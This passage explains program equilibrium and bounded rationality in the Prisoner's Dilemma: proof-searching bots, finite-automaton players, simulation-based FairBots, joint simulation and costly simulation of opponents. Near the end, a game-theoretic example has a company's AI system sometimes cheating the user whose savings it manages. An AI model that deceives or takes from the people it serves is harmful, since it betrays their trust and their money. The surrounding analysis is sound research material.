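DupocBot, however, needs a proof to cooperate. Its proof system can easily prove that the two texts are different, but it must also prove that CupodTrollBot finds no proof that they are the same. An inconsistent system would contain such a proof, so DupocBot needs a short proof that its proof system is consistent, at least for proofs of up to about $k$ symbols.

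The system can't prove its own consistency, but for each fixed $n$ it can prove that no proof of up to $n$ symbols ends in a contradiction, because there are only finitely many such proofs to check. The logicians Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that proving this takes at least $n^{\epsilon}$ symbols for some $\epsilon$ above zero. According to Duclaux and colleagues, nobody knows whether about $n$ symbols are enough.

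If DupocBot finds its proof, both programs cooperate and get 2. The system then has a proof, only about $k$ symbols long, of its own consistency up to about $k$ symbols. If no consistency proof that short exists, DupocBot cannot verify that CupodTrollBot cooperates, so DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1.

The other eight undecided pairings have the same structure. One of them is CupodBot against CIMCIC, which Critch and colleagues had already listed as open. Three outcomes remain possible for that pairing: both cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues usually report the undecided pairings assuming that the required proofs don't fit within the search limit, and repeat their analysis under the opposite assumption.

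The problem also affects PrudentBot, which could use a stronger proof system for its DefectBot test if proofs were unlimited. Critch and colleagues had asked for a version with a limited proof search, and Duclaux and colleagues construct one. It still defects against CooperateBot and gets 3. But when it meets its own copy, each must prove within $k$ symbols that the other's search fails against DefectBot, so it is unknown whether they get 2 each or 0 each. The same is true when this PrudentBot meets DupocBot.

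If DupocBot had a sufficiently larger budget than CupodTrollBot, that would solve its problem with CupodTrollBot, because its proof could then include an exhaustive check of CupodTrollBot's smaller search. Two PrudentBots can't both use this remedy, since each would need a much larger budget than the other. Two DupocBots don't need it, because each has to prove only that the other's search succeeds.

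### A short proof that no machine finds

All of these results concern whether a proof of at most $k$ characters exists, and they assume that the program finds every such proof, however long the search takes. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are $100^{50}$, or $10^{100}$, strings of 50 characters. No computer could check them all, and a proof that two DupocBots cooperate would certainly be longer than 50 characters. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs do without running the searches.

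No one knows how large $k$ has to be, either. The theorem guarantees a threshold without giving a number. For ordinary budgets, the proved bound is too loose to guarantee that the proof fits. When $k$ is a trillion, $\lg k$ is about 40, and $40^{16}$ is about $4\times10^{25}$, far above $k$. The shortest proof could still be much shorter than the bound.

Critch and colleagues point out that both programs could avoid the slow alphabetical search by trying the right proof first, and would then cooperate in a fraction of a second. But the players would have to know in advance which proof to put first, and its details depend on how the other program is written. They propose using the search methods of existing proof assistants instead, and conjecture that two DupocBots built this way could cooperate on an ordinary retail computer. They leave open how much the two programs could differ before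 the search becomes too slow.

The theorem still holds if an exhaustive search runs in a different order, but it may not hold if the search stops early. It assumes that the program cooperates whenever a proof exists within the budget, which is false if the program stops after an hour and misses the proof. After missing a proof, DupocBot defects, which may lose it a cooperative partner but never exposes it to exploitation, whereas CupodBot cooperates and may get −1.

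Critch and colleagues' randomised version of DupocBot suggests how a rule could allow for some failures. The program searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability $q$. For large $k$, two copies both cooperate with probability at least $2q-1$. With the reference payoffs, each has an expected payoff of $2q$, or 1.8 when $q$ is 0.9, so cooperation declines gradually as the programs become less reliable. The two copies remain in equilibrium because an opponent must cooperate with probability at least $q$ to pass the test and gains nothing by cooperating more often. However, this works only if the rule states how often failures occur and the failures are random, since a deterministic search that misses a proof once will miss it every time.

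## Players too simple to count to the last round

Although a limited proof search makes it harder for programs to cooperate, limited memory can make it easier. Limited memory can help even when the players don't read each other's code, as long as they play each other more than once.

Suppose Row and Column play the reference Prisoner's Dilemma $N$ times, both know $N$, and each sees what the other did in every earlier round. In the last round, neither can punish a defection later, so both defect, as they would in a single play. In the round before, both know that nothing they do will change the last round, so they defect then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both defect in every round. Each gets 0 in total, although each would have had $2N$ if both had always cooperated.

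In every Nash equilibrium, both players defect in every round. Suppose the players have fixed their strategies and somebody cooperates. In the last round with any cooperation, a player who cooperates could defect instead and keep defecting to the end. She would gain 1 in that round and lose nothing afterwards, because both were going to defect from then on. Yet *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) points out that people in experiments achieve some cooperation.

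The induction in the electronic mail game starts from the case where no message has been sent and adds a step for each message, much as backward induction starts at the last round and adds a step for each earlier one. In both games, a longer sequence makes the argument longer without changing its conclusion. Players defect whether there are ten rounds or a million, but if the game never ends, there is no last round to start from and they can sustain cooperation.

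However, the induction in the electronic mail game arises because players are unsure which messages arrived, whereas players in the repeated game know all the facts. The induction in the repeated game depends only on players being able to tell which round it is, which players with limited memory may be unable to do.

### Counting states

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states. Each state specifies an action, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the other player just did. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, measures a strategy's complexity by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. A machine that always defects needs one state. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous action, needs two:

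```
Tit-for-tat (starts in state 1):
    state 1: cooperate
    state 2: defect
    after each round, go to state 1 if the other player cooperated
                      and to state 2 if the other player defected
```

Suppose $N=10$ and Column plays tit-for-tat. Each time Row cooperates before the last round, she pays 1 now and gets 3 in the next round, when Column copies her. Let $c_t$ be 1 if she cooperates in round $t$ and 0 if she defects. Her total payoff is

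$$3+2(c_1+\dots+c_9)-c_{10}.$$

She gets 20 by always cooperating. The only plan that does better is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which gets her 21. Any earlier defection loses her 2, and she can gain at most 1 in the last round.

Row needs ten states for this plan. Column cooperates in all ten rounds, so Row's machine receives the same input every time, and only its own state distinguishes one round from another. With nine states or fewer, the machine must return to an earlier state by round 10 and then repeat the same cycle. Its state in round 10 is therefore one in which it has already cooperated, so it cooperates again.

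If the rules allow at most nine states, two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium. The University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of course slides, gives the general rule that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium of the $N$-round game whenever machines may have at least 2 but fewer than $N$ states. The other limits for ten rounds follow from the definitions:

| Most states each player may have | Equilibria of the ten-round game |
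|---|---|
| 1 | Only defection throughout, because a one-state machine can't punish |
| 2 to 9 | Two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium |
| 10 to 1,022 | Only defection throughout, unless the players randomise |
| 1,023 or more | Only defection throughout |

A machine with ten states can play any fixed list of ten actions, which is enough to defect in the last cooperative round. A machine with 1,023 states can have a separate state for every possible record of the other player's earlier actions, so it can carry out any strategy.

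The nine-state limit works only if the machines' moves are predictable. For example, a machine could have eight cooperative states in a row and a ninth in which it defects for good. After each round in a cooperative state, it moves to the next state with probability 7/9 and otherwise stays where it is. Against tit-for-tat, it starts to defect in round 10 with probability 0.238, which gains 1, and in round 9 with probability 0.134, which loses 1. On average it gets about 20.10, slightly more than tit-for-tat would. (This calculation is not from the literature.) Neyman does not settle the general theory of such machines, but thinks that an equilibrium he constructed for finitely repeated games remains an equilibrium when they are allowed.

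### How large the machines can be

Players who randomise over machines can cooperate even when the machines have far more states than the game has rounds. Neyman published the first such theorem in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985). Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the most states that each player may have. For every positive integer $k$, there is a number $N_0$ such that if $N\ge N_0$ and

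$$N^{1/k}\;\le\;\min(m_1,m_2)\;\le\;\max(m_1,m_2)\;\le\;N^k,$$

then the game has a mixed-strategy equilibrium with average payoffs within $1/k$ of the cooperative ones. With $k=10$, each player averages at least 1.9 per round, even with as many as $N^{10}$ states. The theorem doesn't give a value for $N_0$, so it can't settle what happens in a game of ten rounds.

In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended the result to any subexponential number of states, which means that the logarithm of the number grows more slowly than $N$. The Illinois slides outline their proof:

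1. Each player opens with a random sequence of $d$ moves, called a business card, which the other has to memorise.
2. The players use the next $d$ rounds to even out any difference in payoffs.
3. They cooperate for a number of rounds, and then both play back a sequence computed from the two cards. They repeat this step until the game ends.
4. If either player departs from the pattern, the other defects from then on.

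There are $2^d$ possible cards, so a machine that can store any of them needs at least $2^d$ states. Cards of 20 moves occupy about a million states. A player could free some of these states to count rounds, but her machine could no longer store every card, and she would risk permanent defection for a small gain at the end. The method works as long as the cards take up only a small part of the game, so the number of states must be subexponential. Neyman shows that for some constant $c$, machines with at least $e^{cN}$ states have the same equilibrium payoffs as unlimited players.

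*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such patterns achieve cooperation by using up the machine's states and will collapse with any noise. This is a serious weakness of the business-card proof, since a single misread move could end cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat with a limit of nine states doesn't depend on such a pattern.

Only one of the players has to be limited. According to *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, if both machines have at least as many states as there are rounds, and one of them has only a subexponential number, the players can come close to any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what the other can't prevent it from getting.

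A ten-round example, not taken from that paper, shows why. Suppose Row can have at most eight states and Column can have any number. Row plays tit-for-tat. Column cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, but if Row ever defects, he defects from then on. Column gets 21 and Row gets 17. Row would get 19 by defecting from round 9, but she would need nine states to count that far. The latest she can start is round 8, which also gives her 17, so she gains nothing by switching and the induction stops after one step.

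An automaton needs $N$ states to count to $N$, but an ordinary program can count past a billion with 30 binary digits. A strategy's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that describes it. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* reports a 2005 result by Lacôte that players can sustain cooperation in finitely repeated games if and only if one player's strategy has a Kolmogorov complexity substantially smaller than the number of rounds.

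### When states cost something

Neyman sets a maximum size and applies no penalty below it. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) describes the other main approach, which penalizes players for computation. That approach goes back to *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) and can make cooperation harder.

Rubinstein's players repeat the game forever, with the same payoffs as in the reference game. Each chooses a machine that achieves the highest average payoff and, among those, one with the fewest states. Two tit-for-tat machines are no longer in equilibrium, because neither ever uses its defecting state. Row can remove that state and still average 2. Her machine then always cooperates, and Column can average 3 by always defecting.

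Rubinstein requires that neither player would want to change machines at any stage of the game. No pair of machines that meets this condition gives both players an average of 2. The best equal outcome is 1 each, which they get by alternating, with one defecting while the other cooperates. If Column refuses to cooperate when his turn comes, Row's machine stays in its defecting state until he does. The machine already needs this state for Row's turn to defect, so the threat requires no extra state.

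In this game, a player can deviate undetected by removing an unused punishment from its machine, because each machine observes only the other's actions. A program that compared the machines' texts, as CliqueBot does, would detect the change.

*Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information* describes a similar effect in a simulation of the finitely repeated game. A population of automata mostly defected at first but evolved to cooperate. Cooperation broke down when the simulation penalised automata for their size, but often survived when it penalised them for switching states.

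The effect of penalising memory or computation depends on how the penalty is applied. In *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, Hernández and Solan (2014) prove that the full folk theorem holds again if memory lowers a player's payoff and players can randomise over automata. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) use penalties for computation to explain observed behaviour in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, although some games have no Nash equilibrium in their framework.

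In the ten-round game, suppose the first two states carry no deduction and each further state lowers a player's payoff by more than 1/8. Timing a defection for the last round takes eight extra states, so the player loses more than the 1 it gains. Tit-for-tat can keep its punishment state without a deduction. If the second state also lowered the payoff, Row would rather remove it. Deductions therefore support cooperation here only if they apply to the states used for counting rounds and not to the one used for punishment.

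### Players who reason only a few steps

A limit on reasoning can also stop the induction in the electronic mail game. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, shows that the predictions don't depend on the highest levels of belief if players reason to a limited depth. His results cover level-$k$ models, in which a level-0 player follows some simple rule and each higher-level player best-responds to the level just below.

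This version uses the earlier payoffs and isn't from his paper. Suppose a level-0 player chooses B as soon as they know that the state is b. A level-1 player 1 waits for one confirmation, because without it her message probably got lost. Each player needs one more message for every two further levels. At level 4, player 1 chooses B after two confirmations and player 2 after three messages, so both choose B if the first five messages arrive.

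With a loss rate of 0.1, player 1 expects a payoff of 0.78 and player 2 expects 0.84. With a loss rate of 0.01, they expect 0.97 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 each in Rubinstein's equilibrium. As the loss rate approaches 0, both expected payoffs approach 1, without either player seeing the other's code.

This depends on what level-0 players do. If they always choose A, so does everyone above them. The players are also wrong about each other, since each level-4 player believes the other is at level 3. If player 1 knew that player 2 was waiting for a third message, she would wait longer too.

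Some players may suspect that their opponent reasons further than they do. Level-$k$ models leave out this possibility. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2022) proposes a way to identify such players and tests it experimentally.

### Making time expensive

Discounting can replace a fixed limit on computation with a gradual penalty. The blog post *Discounted Time* (Computational Complexity, 2008) points out that under a hard one-hour limit, a solution counts as a success after an hour but a failure after 61 minutes. It suggests multiplying the solution's value by $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps, with $\varepsilon$ around $10^{-12}$. A payoff of 2 is then still worth 1.998 after a billion steps, but only 0.74 after a trillion.

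*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) applies this idea to programs that read each other's code. It allows general programs, not only Tennenholtz's loop-free ones. Its folk theorem covers payoffs that players can reach by coordinating their random choices, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to with non-random actions.

Discounting favours programs that decide quickly. Two CliqueBots lose almost nothing by comparing their files, while an exhaustive search for a long proof would reduce the payoff to almost zero. Discounting also shrinks losses, so with the reference payoffs, a program about to get −1 would do better by continuing to run. Adding 1 to every payoff removes this incentive.

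### Whether the limit is real

Outside Fortnow's model, players can cooperate in these ways without reading each other's code, but each has to believe that the other is limited. Some doubt about this does little harm. Suppose that in the ten-round game each player's machine has ten or more states with probability $r$, and otherwise has nine. Neither player knows which kind the other has. The following calculation is not from the literature.

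Players with nine states play tit-for-tat, and players with larger machines do the same until round 10, when they defect. A nine-state player expects $20-3r$. Her best alternative, defecting from round 9, yields 19, so she sticks with tit-for-tat as long as $r$ is at most 1/3. With $r=0.1$, she expects 19.7 and a player with a larger machine expects 20.7. Unlike in the electronic mail game, payoffs decline gradually as $r$ rises. The players still cooperate for nine rounds.

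*Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* shows, by contrast, that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain why players cooperate.

In the ten-round game, however, $r$ is unlikely to stay low if players can choose their machines in secret. Whenever $r$ is at most 1/3, the larger machine earns 1 more, so each player wants one. If both expect this, they are back in the game where each machine has ten or more states, and players who don't randomise defect from the start.

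In other games, a larger machine could also predict a smaller one. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ, so both need to be unpredictable. Ben-Porath (1991) studied such contests between machines of different sizes. Neyman reports that in long games the larger machine gains almost nothing unless its size grows exponentially with the smaller one's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a one-state machine can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0 by always defecting.

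The players can't discover a larger machine in time by watching it play. In the ten-round game, it cooperates for nine rounds, as tit-for-tat does, and then defects in round 10, when it is too late to respond. They need other evidence of the machine's size, although this evidence can reveal less than its program would. A device with three bits of memory has at most eight states, and against an eight-state player, cooperation can last nine rounds even if the other player's machine is unlimited. The evidence would also have to show that the device has no clock and no outside storage, since it could use either to count the rounds.

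## Running the other program instead of proving things about it

In the ten-round game, players learn about each other only by playing. A program that has another program's code can run that code before playing and see what it does. This requires no understanding of the code, so it works even on a large neural network whose behaviour nobody can prove anything about.

### Two programs that wait for each other

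The obvious rule is to run the other program and copy its action. In the podcast interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains that this would work if the players submitted their programs one after the other. Suppose Row submits the copying rule and Column then chooses a program that doesn't run hers. Column gets 2 if his program cooperates and 0 if it defects, so he chooses one that cooperates.

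If both players submit the copying rule, neither program ever acts. Row's program runs Column's, which runs Row's, and so on, and no run can finish before the one inside it.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, ends the regress by adding a small chance of cooperating without looking:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(other program):
    with probability ε
        cooperate
    otherwise
        run the other program on this program's text
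        and take the same action
```

When two copies meet, each run has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain, so the chain ends with probability 1. The last program to run cooperates, the program that ran it copies that action, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate. A chain contains $1/\varepsilon$ runs on average, or 20 when $\varepsilon=0.05$. Each player's program starts its own chain, so the match takes about 40 runs.

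The induction in the electronic mail game also starts from the simplest case, but it extends the safe action A, rather than cooperation, to the other cases.

To check that two copies are in equilibrium, suppose Row submits an ε-grounded FairBot and Column submits a program that cooperates with it with probability $x$. Row's program cooperates with probability $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)x$. Cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, so Column expects

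$$3\big[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)x\big]-x \;=\; 3\varepsilon+(2-3\varepsilon)x.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below 2/3, this increases with $x$, and Column does best by always cooperating, which gets him 2. At exactly 2/3 he gets 2 whatever he does. Above 2/3, he does better by defecting. Oesterheld gives the same limit in his later note on compatible programs.

| $\varepsilon$ | Payoff of a program that always defects | Average runs per chain |
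|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 2.00 | 1.5 |

The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable, unlike the original FairBot. It averages $-\varepsilon$ against DefectBot. Lowering $\varepsilon$ reduces this loss but lengthens the chain, which Filan finds wasteful, since a proof that two programs cooperate doesn't get longer in this way. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work by recognising that the chain only copies an action upwards and that the action at the bottom is always cooperation. It could then return "cooperate" without making the calls.

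### An imaginary repeated game

The ε-grounded FairBot is a single-round version of tit-for-tat. Cooperating without running the opponent corresponds to tit-for-tat's first move, and running the opponent corresponds to looking at the opponent's previous move. The limit on $\varepsilon$ is also the same in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability $\varepsilon$. A player who cooperates against tit-for-tat loses 1 now and gains 3 in the next round if there is one, so cooperating is worthwhile if $3(1-\varepsilon)\ge1$, or $\varepsilon\le2/3$.

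Oesterheld extends the method to other two-player games and proves that the resulting programs inherit properties of the repeated-game strategies they come from, such as how much more an opponent can earn than the player using the strategy. However, the strategy may respond only to the opponent's last action. Filan mentions that this excludes win-stay, lose-switch, in which a player repeats her own last action if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise. An ε-grounded program can't follow that strategy because it has no record of its own last action.

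Running the opponent also copes better with missing pages than the original FairBot does. Suppose, as before, that each program receives a blank page with probability $q$ and then defects. Two of the original FairBots got 0 for every $q$ above zero. Two ε-grounded FairBots get $2(1-q)$, the same as two CliqueBots, because only the real runs can receive a blank page. A program that runs another one supplies the text itself, so every simulated run goes normally. (This calculation and the next are not from the literature.)

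Mistakes inside the chain are more serious. Suppose that each time a program copies cooperation, it defects by mistake with probability 0.01. One mistake is enough to turn every later action in the chain into defection. Two copies then cooperate with probability

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-0.99(1-\varepsilon)},$$

which is 84% when $\varepsilon=0.05$ and only 50% when $\varepsilon=0.01$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ leaves less for a defector to take but gives mistakes more steps in which to occur. Nor are the copies still in equilibrium. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ they get 1.68 each, and a player who switches to CooperateBot gets 1.97.

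A more forgiving program restores the equilibrium. If it responds to a defection by cooperating about 64% of the time, two copies get 1.97 each. But it has to forgive so often that DefectBot also earns 1.97 against it, so players have no reason to prefer cooperating.

### Whether to exploit CooperateBot

Like the original FairBot, the ε-grounded version cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2 when it could have gotten 3 by defecting. Oesterheld tells Filan that this may be wise if a strategic player wrote the opposing program. For example, Column might choose at random from a sequence of programs. The first is CooperateBot, and each later program runs Row's program against the previous one and copies what Row's program does.

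Suppose Column submits CooperateBot with probability 5% and each higher program 0.95 times as often as the one below. If Row's program defects against CooperateBot, Row gains 1 in the 5% of cases where Column has submitted CooperateBot. But in another 4.75% of cases, Column has submitted the second program, which defects because Row's program defected in its simulation, and Row loses 3. On average, Row loses about 0.09 by exploiting CooperateBot.

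Filan objects that most of what an agent meets isn't an agent. A water bottle, for example, "cooperates" unconditionally, but nobody is using it to test how people treat water bottles. He would like a program to simulate what the opponent would do if the program defected, and to cooperate only if defecting would change the opponent's action. That requires two simulations at each step, and each of those may start two more.

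### Why the method fails with three players

The same problem arises with three players, because each program has two opponents to run. Cooper and colleagues show that chains of ε-grounded programs may then never end. If every run starts two more with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the probability $h$ that the whole process stops satisfies

$$h=\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)h^2.$$

For $\varepsilon$ below one half, the relevant solution is $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the programs have only a 5.3% chance of ever producing an action.

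Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by each running just one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which a cooperator gives 1 to every player, including herself, and a defector keeps 2. If each program copies the opponent it runs, the players can sustain cooperation when $\varepsilon\le1/3$. It doesn't matter who defected first, because the punishment is to defect against everybody.

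Their main example requires more information. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can cooperate, which has no effect on payoffs, or punish one of the others by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the remaining one. Suppose player 2 defects:

| Response to player 2's defection | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
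|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Player 3 defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Player 1 punishes player 2 and player 3 defects | 0 | 5 | 11 |

Everyone gets 6 if all three cooperate, so only both punishments together make player 2's defection unprofitable.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, players 2 and 3 run each other, and player 1 runs one of them at random. If player 2 defects, player 3 defects in response, so player 1 sees a defection whichever of them she runs and can't tell who defected first. If she punishes the player she has run, she punishes each of them half the time and the transfers cancel out. Player 2 then averages 8, more than the 6 from cooperating.

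Always running player 2's program doesn't help either. If player 3 defects first, player 2 retaliates. Player 1 sees only the retaliation and punishes player 2, so player 3 gets 11. Cooper and colleagues check the other ways of dividing player 1's attention and find that none works.

### Shared random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1:

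1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below $\varepsilon$. Call this count $T$. It is the same for every program that uses the same $\varepsilon$.
2. If $T$ is zero, the program plays its opening action.
3. Otherwise, it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence with between 1 and $T$ numbers removed from the front. These runs have counts from $T-1$ down to 0.
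4. It now has a complete record of what everyone did at each earlier step, and it chooses its action from that record.

Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process must end. A shortened random sequence looks like any other random sequence, so a program can't determine from its input whether it is being simulated.

In the three-player example, player 1 can now punish whoever defected first, while players 2 and 3 defect if anyone has defected. A player 2 who always defects gets 11 if $T$ is zero and 5 otherwise, an average of $5+6\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ this is 5.3, and cooperation is better as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/6.

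Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. Players can reach any payoffs possible with coordinated random choices, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold that player to. Tennenholtz's theorem covers only payoffs from independent choices.

The nested runs still multiply, and for small $\varepsilon$ the expected running time is infinite even though the programs always stop. But most of the runs are repeats, so if the programs store and reuse results, three players need only three simulations for each earlier step. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ there are 19 earlier steps on average, which require an average of 57 simulations.

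### What the players lose without them

If the programs have only private random numbers, their simulations no longer agree. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each gets 10 if all cooperate. A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing. If several defect, the first two in numerical order get 14 each. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If at least two do so, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does. If only one does, the lawyer costs him 1 when nobody defects and has no effect when somebody does.

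Suppose pirate 1's program defects whenever one of its random numbers is below 3/4. Pirate 2 simulates it with his own random numbers and pirate 3 with hers, so each sees a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 really does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and otherwise averages 13, so she expects

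$$\tfrac{9}{16}\times 9+\tfrac{7}{16}\times 13=10.75.$$

If they respond by defecting instead, she expects about 10.66. Either way, she expects more than the 10 she would get from cooperating. With shared random numbers, the other two would see the same record and hire their lawyers together. A pirate who always defected would then get 14 with probability $\varepsilon$ and 9 otherwise, which averages 9.25 when $\varepsilon=0.05$.

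Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared random numbers. The proof excludes programs that punish by refusing to stop. Tennenholtz's programs can sustain full cooperation because they compare texts and so detect every deviation at the same moment. Simulation removes the need to agree on an exact text, but it makes some agreements impossible.

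These losses occur only when it matters whether punishments coincide. Cooper and colleagues recover a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. These games include their first three-player example, where cooperation survives without shared random numbers for $\varepsilon$ below 1/6.

Private randomness can also let a cheat slip past a single check. In another of their examples, player 1 can keep 3 or send it to player 2, who receives 6 and either keeps everything or returns 4. Suppose player 1 runs player 2's program once and sends the money if it behaves fairly. If the program is greedy with probability $q$, player 2 expects

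$$(1-q)(2+4q).$$

This is 2.25 when $q=1/4$, compared with 2 from always being fair. If player 1 runs the program twice with fresh random numbers and requires a fair result both times, the first factor becomes $(1-q)^2$. Player 2 then gets 1.69 at $q=1/4$ and can't get more than 2 at any $q$. The extra run is safe here because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone.

### One simulation for everyone to watch

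The agents could watch a joint simulation of their whole interaction instead of running each other separately. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, first show that a single simulation doesn't help. Two agents watch copies of themselves play the Prisoner's Dilemma and then play it for real. Because the copies have no simulation to watch, any agent that has seen one can infer that its own choice is real and that nobody will react to it, so both agents defect.

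The simulated agents can therefore watch simulations too, with a small chance at each level, say 1%, that the device won't run another. Only the real agents' actions affect the payoffs. An agent that has watched, say, 30 nested simulations could be real or part of a simulation that others are watching.

Let $p$ be the chance that the device runs a further simulation. The probability that exactly $k$ simulations precede the real choice is $p^k(1-p)$. This is also the weight of round $k+1$ in an infinitely repeated game where each round counts $p$ times as much as the one before. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games give the same expected payoffs for every combination of strategies. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies when $p$ is close enough to 1.

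The agents can sustain cooperation by agreeing to defect if any simulation shows a defection. With $p=0.99$, an agent deciding what to do has a 1% chance of being real. Defecting gains 1 if the agent is real, but if it is simulated, the real payoff falls from 2 to 0. In the reference game, the expected change is

$$0.01\times1-0.99\times2=-1.97.$$

Philosophers disagree about what an agent should believe when it can't tell which of several identical situations it is in. Kovarik and colleagues largely avoid this dispute because each agent sees how many simulations lie below it before it acts, and only one pair of agents in the sequence sees any given number. Most of the competing theories therefore assign the same probabilities here.

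The device can also enforce unfair agreements. For example, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by 10. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

### When checking costs something

So far, running the other program has been free. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay for it. In their main example, Alice has \$100,000 and considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system behaves, they share a profit of \$50,000. If it cheats, Bobble takes all \$150,000. Alice can also walk out, or pay a programmer \$7,000 to simulate the system first and then hire it only if it is going to behave. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars and with Alice's first,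 are:

| | System behaves | System cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Alice would skip the \$7,000 simulation if Bobble's system were certain to behave, but Bobble would make it cheat if she never simulated it. In any equilibrium where they do business, the system must therefore sometimes cheat, and Alice must sometimes trust it without simulating it.

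Let $y$ be the probability that the system cheats. Simulating saves Alice 100 when it cheats and always costs her 7, so she is willing to randomize over whether to simulate only if $100y=7$, or $y=7\%$. Let $s$ be the probability that she simulates. Bobble gets 25 by behaving and $150(1-s)$ by cheating, and these are equal when $s=5/6$. Alice then expects \$16,250 and Bobble \$25,000, whereas both got nothing when Alice walked out. She loses her savings with probability $0.07\times1/6$, or about 1.2%.

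The same steps give the result for other costs:

| Cost of simulating | Chance of cheating | How often Alice simulates | Alice's payoff | Bobble's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| Just under 20 | Almost 20% | 5/6 | Just above 0 | 25 |
| Above 20 | Alice walks out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the cost of simulation makes Bobble cheat less often, but it doesn't make Alice simulate more often. She has to simulate at the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and cooperating, and his payoffs don't depend on her cost. As the cost rises, Alice's payoff declines gradually to 0, but Bobble's drops from 25 to 0 when the cost passes 20.

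A low simulation cost doesn't guarantee trust, either. At a cost of 7, there are also equilibria in which the system cheats at least 72% of the time and Alice walks out without checking. Bobble gains nothing by not cheating if Alice isn't going to check.

### When simulation helps and when it harms

Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting one player simulate the other can make both better off if simulating barely reduces the simulator's payoff and the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. More exactly, suppose the simulated player could publicly commit to an action and the simulator then chose her best response. If this would always leave both better off than any equilibrium of the original game, then allowing simulation creates a new equilibrium that is also better for both, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.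 The theorem assumes that when the simulator has several equally good responses, the simulated player does equally well whichever she chooses.

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't meet this condition. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has seen the other's action does whatever is best for her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always best, so simulating the other player would be pointless. An ε-grounded FairBot makes simulation useful because it copies cooperation even though defecting would earn more at that moment.

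In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the player who uses it. But having the option can also hurt her, even if it is free. In this example from the paper, Row can simulate Column:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, L is better for Column whatever Row does, so Row plays D and gets 2. If Row is going to simulate Column before she moves, he can commit to R, knowing that she will respond with U. Column then gets 2 instead of 1, and Row gets 1 instead of 2.

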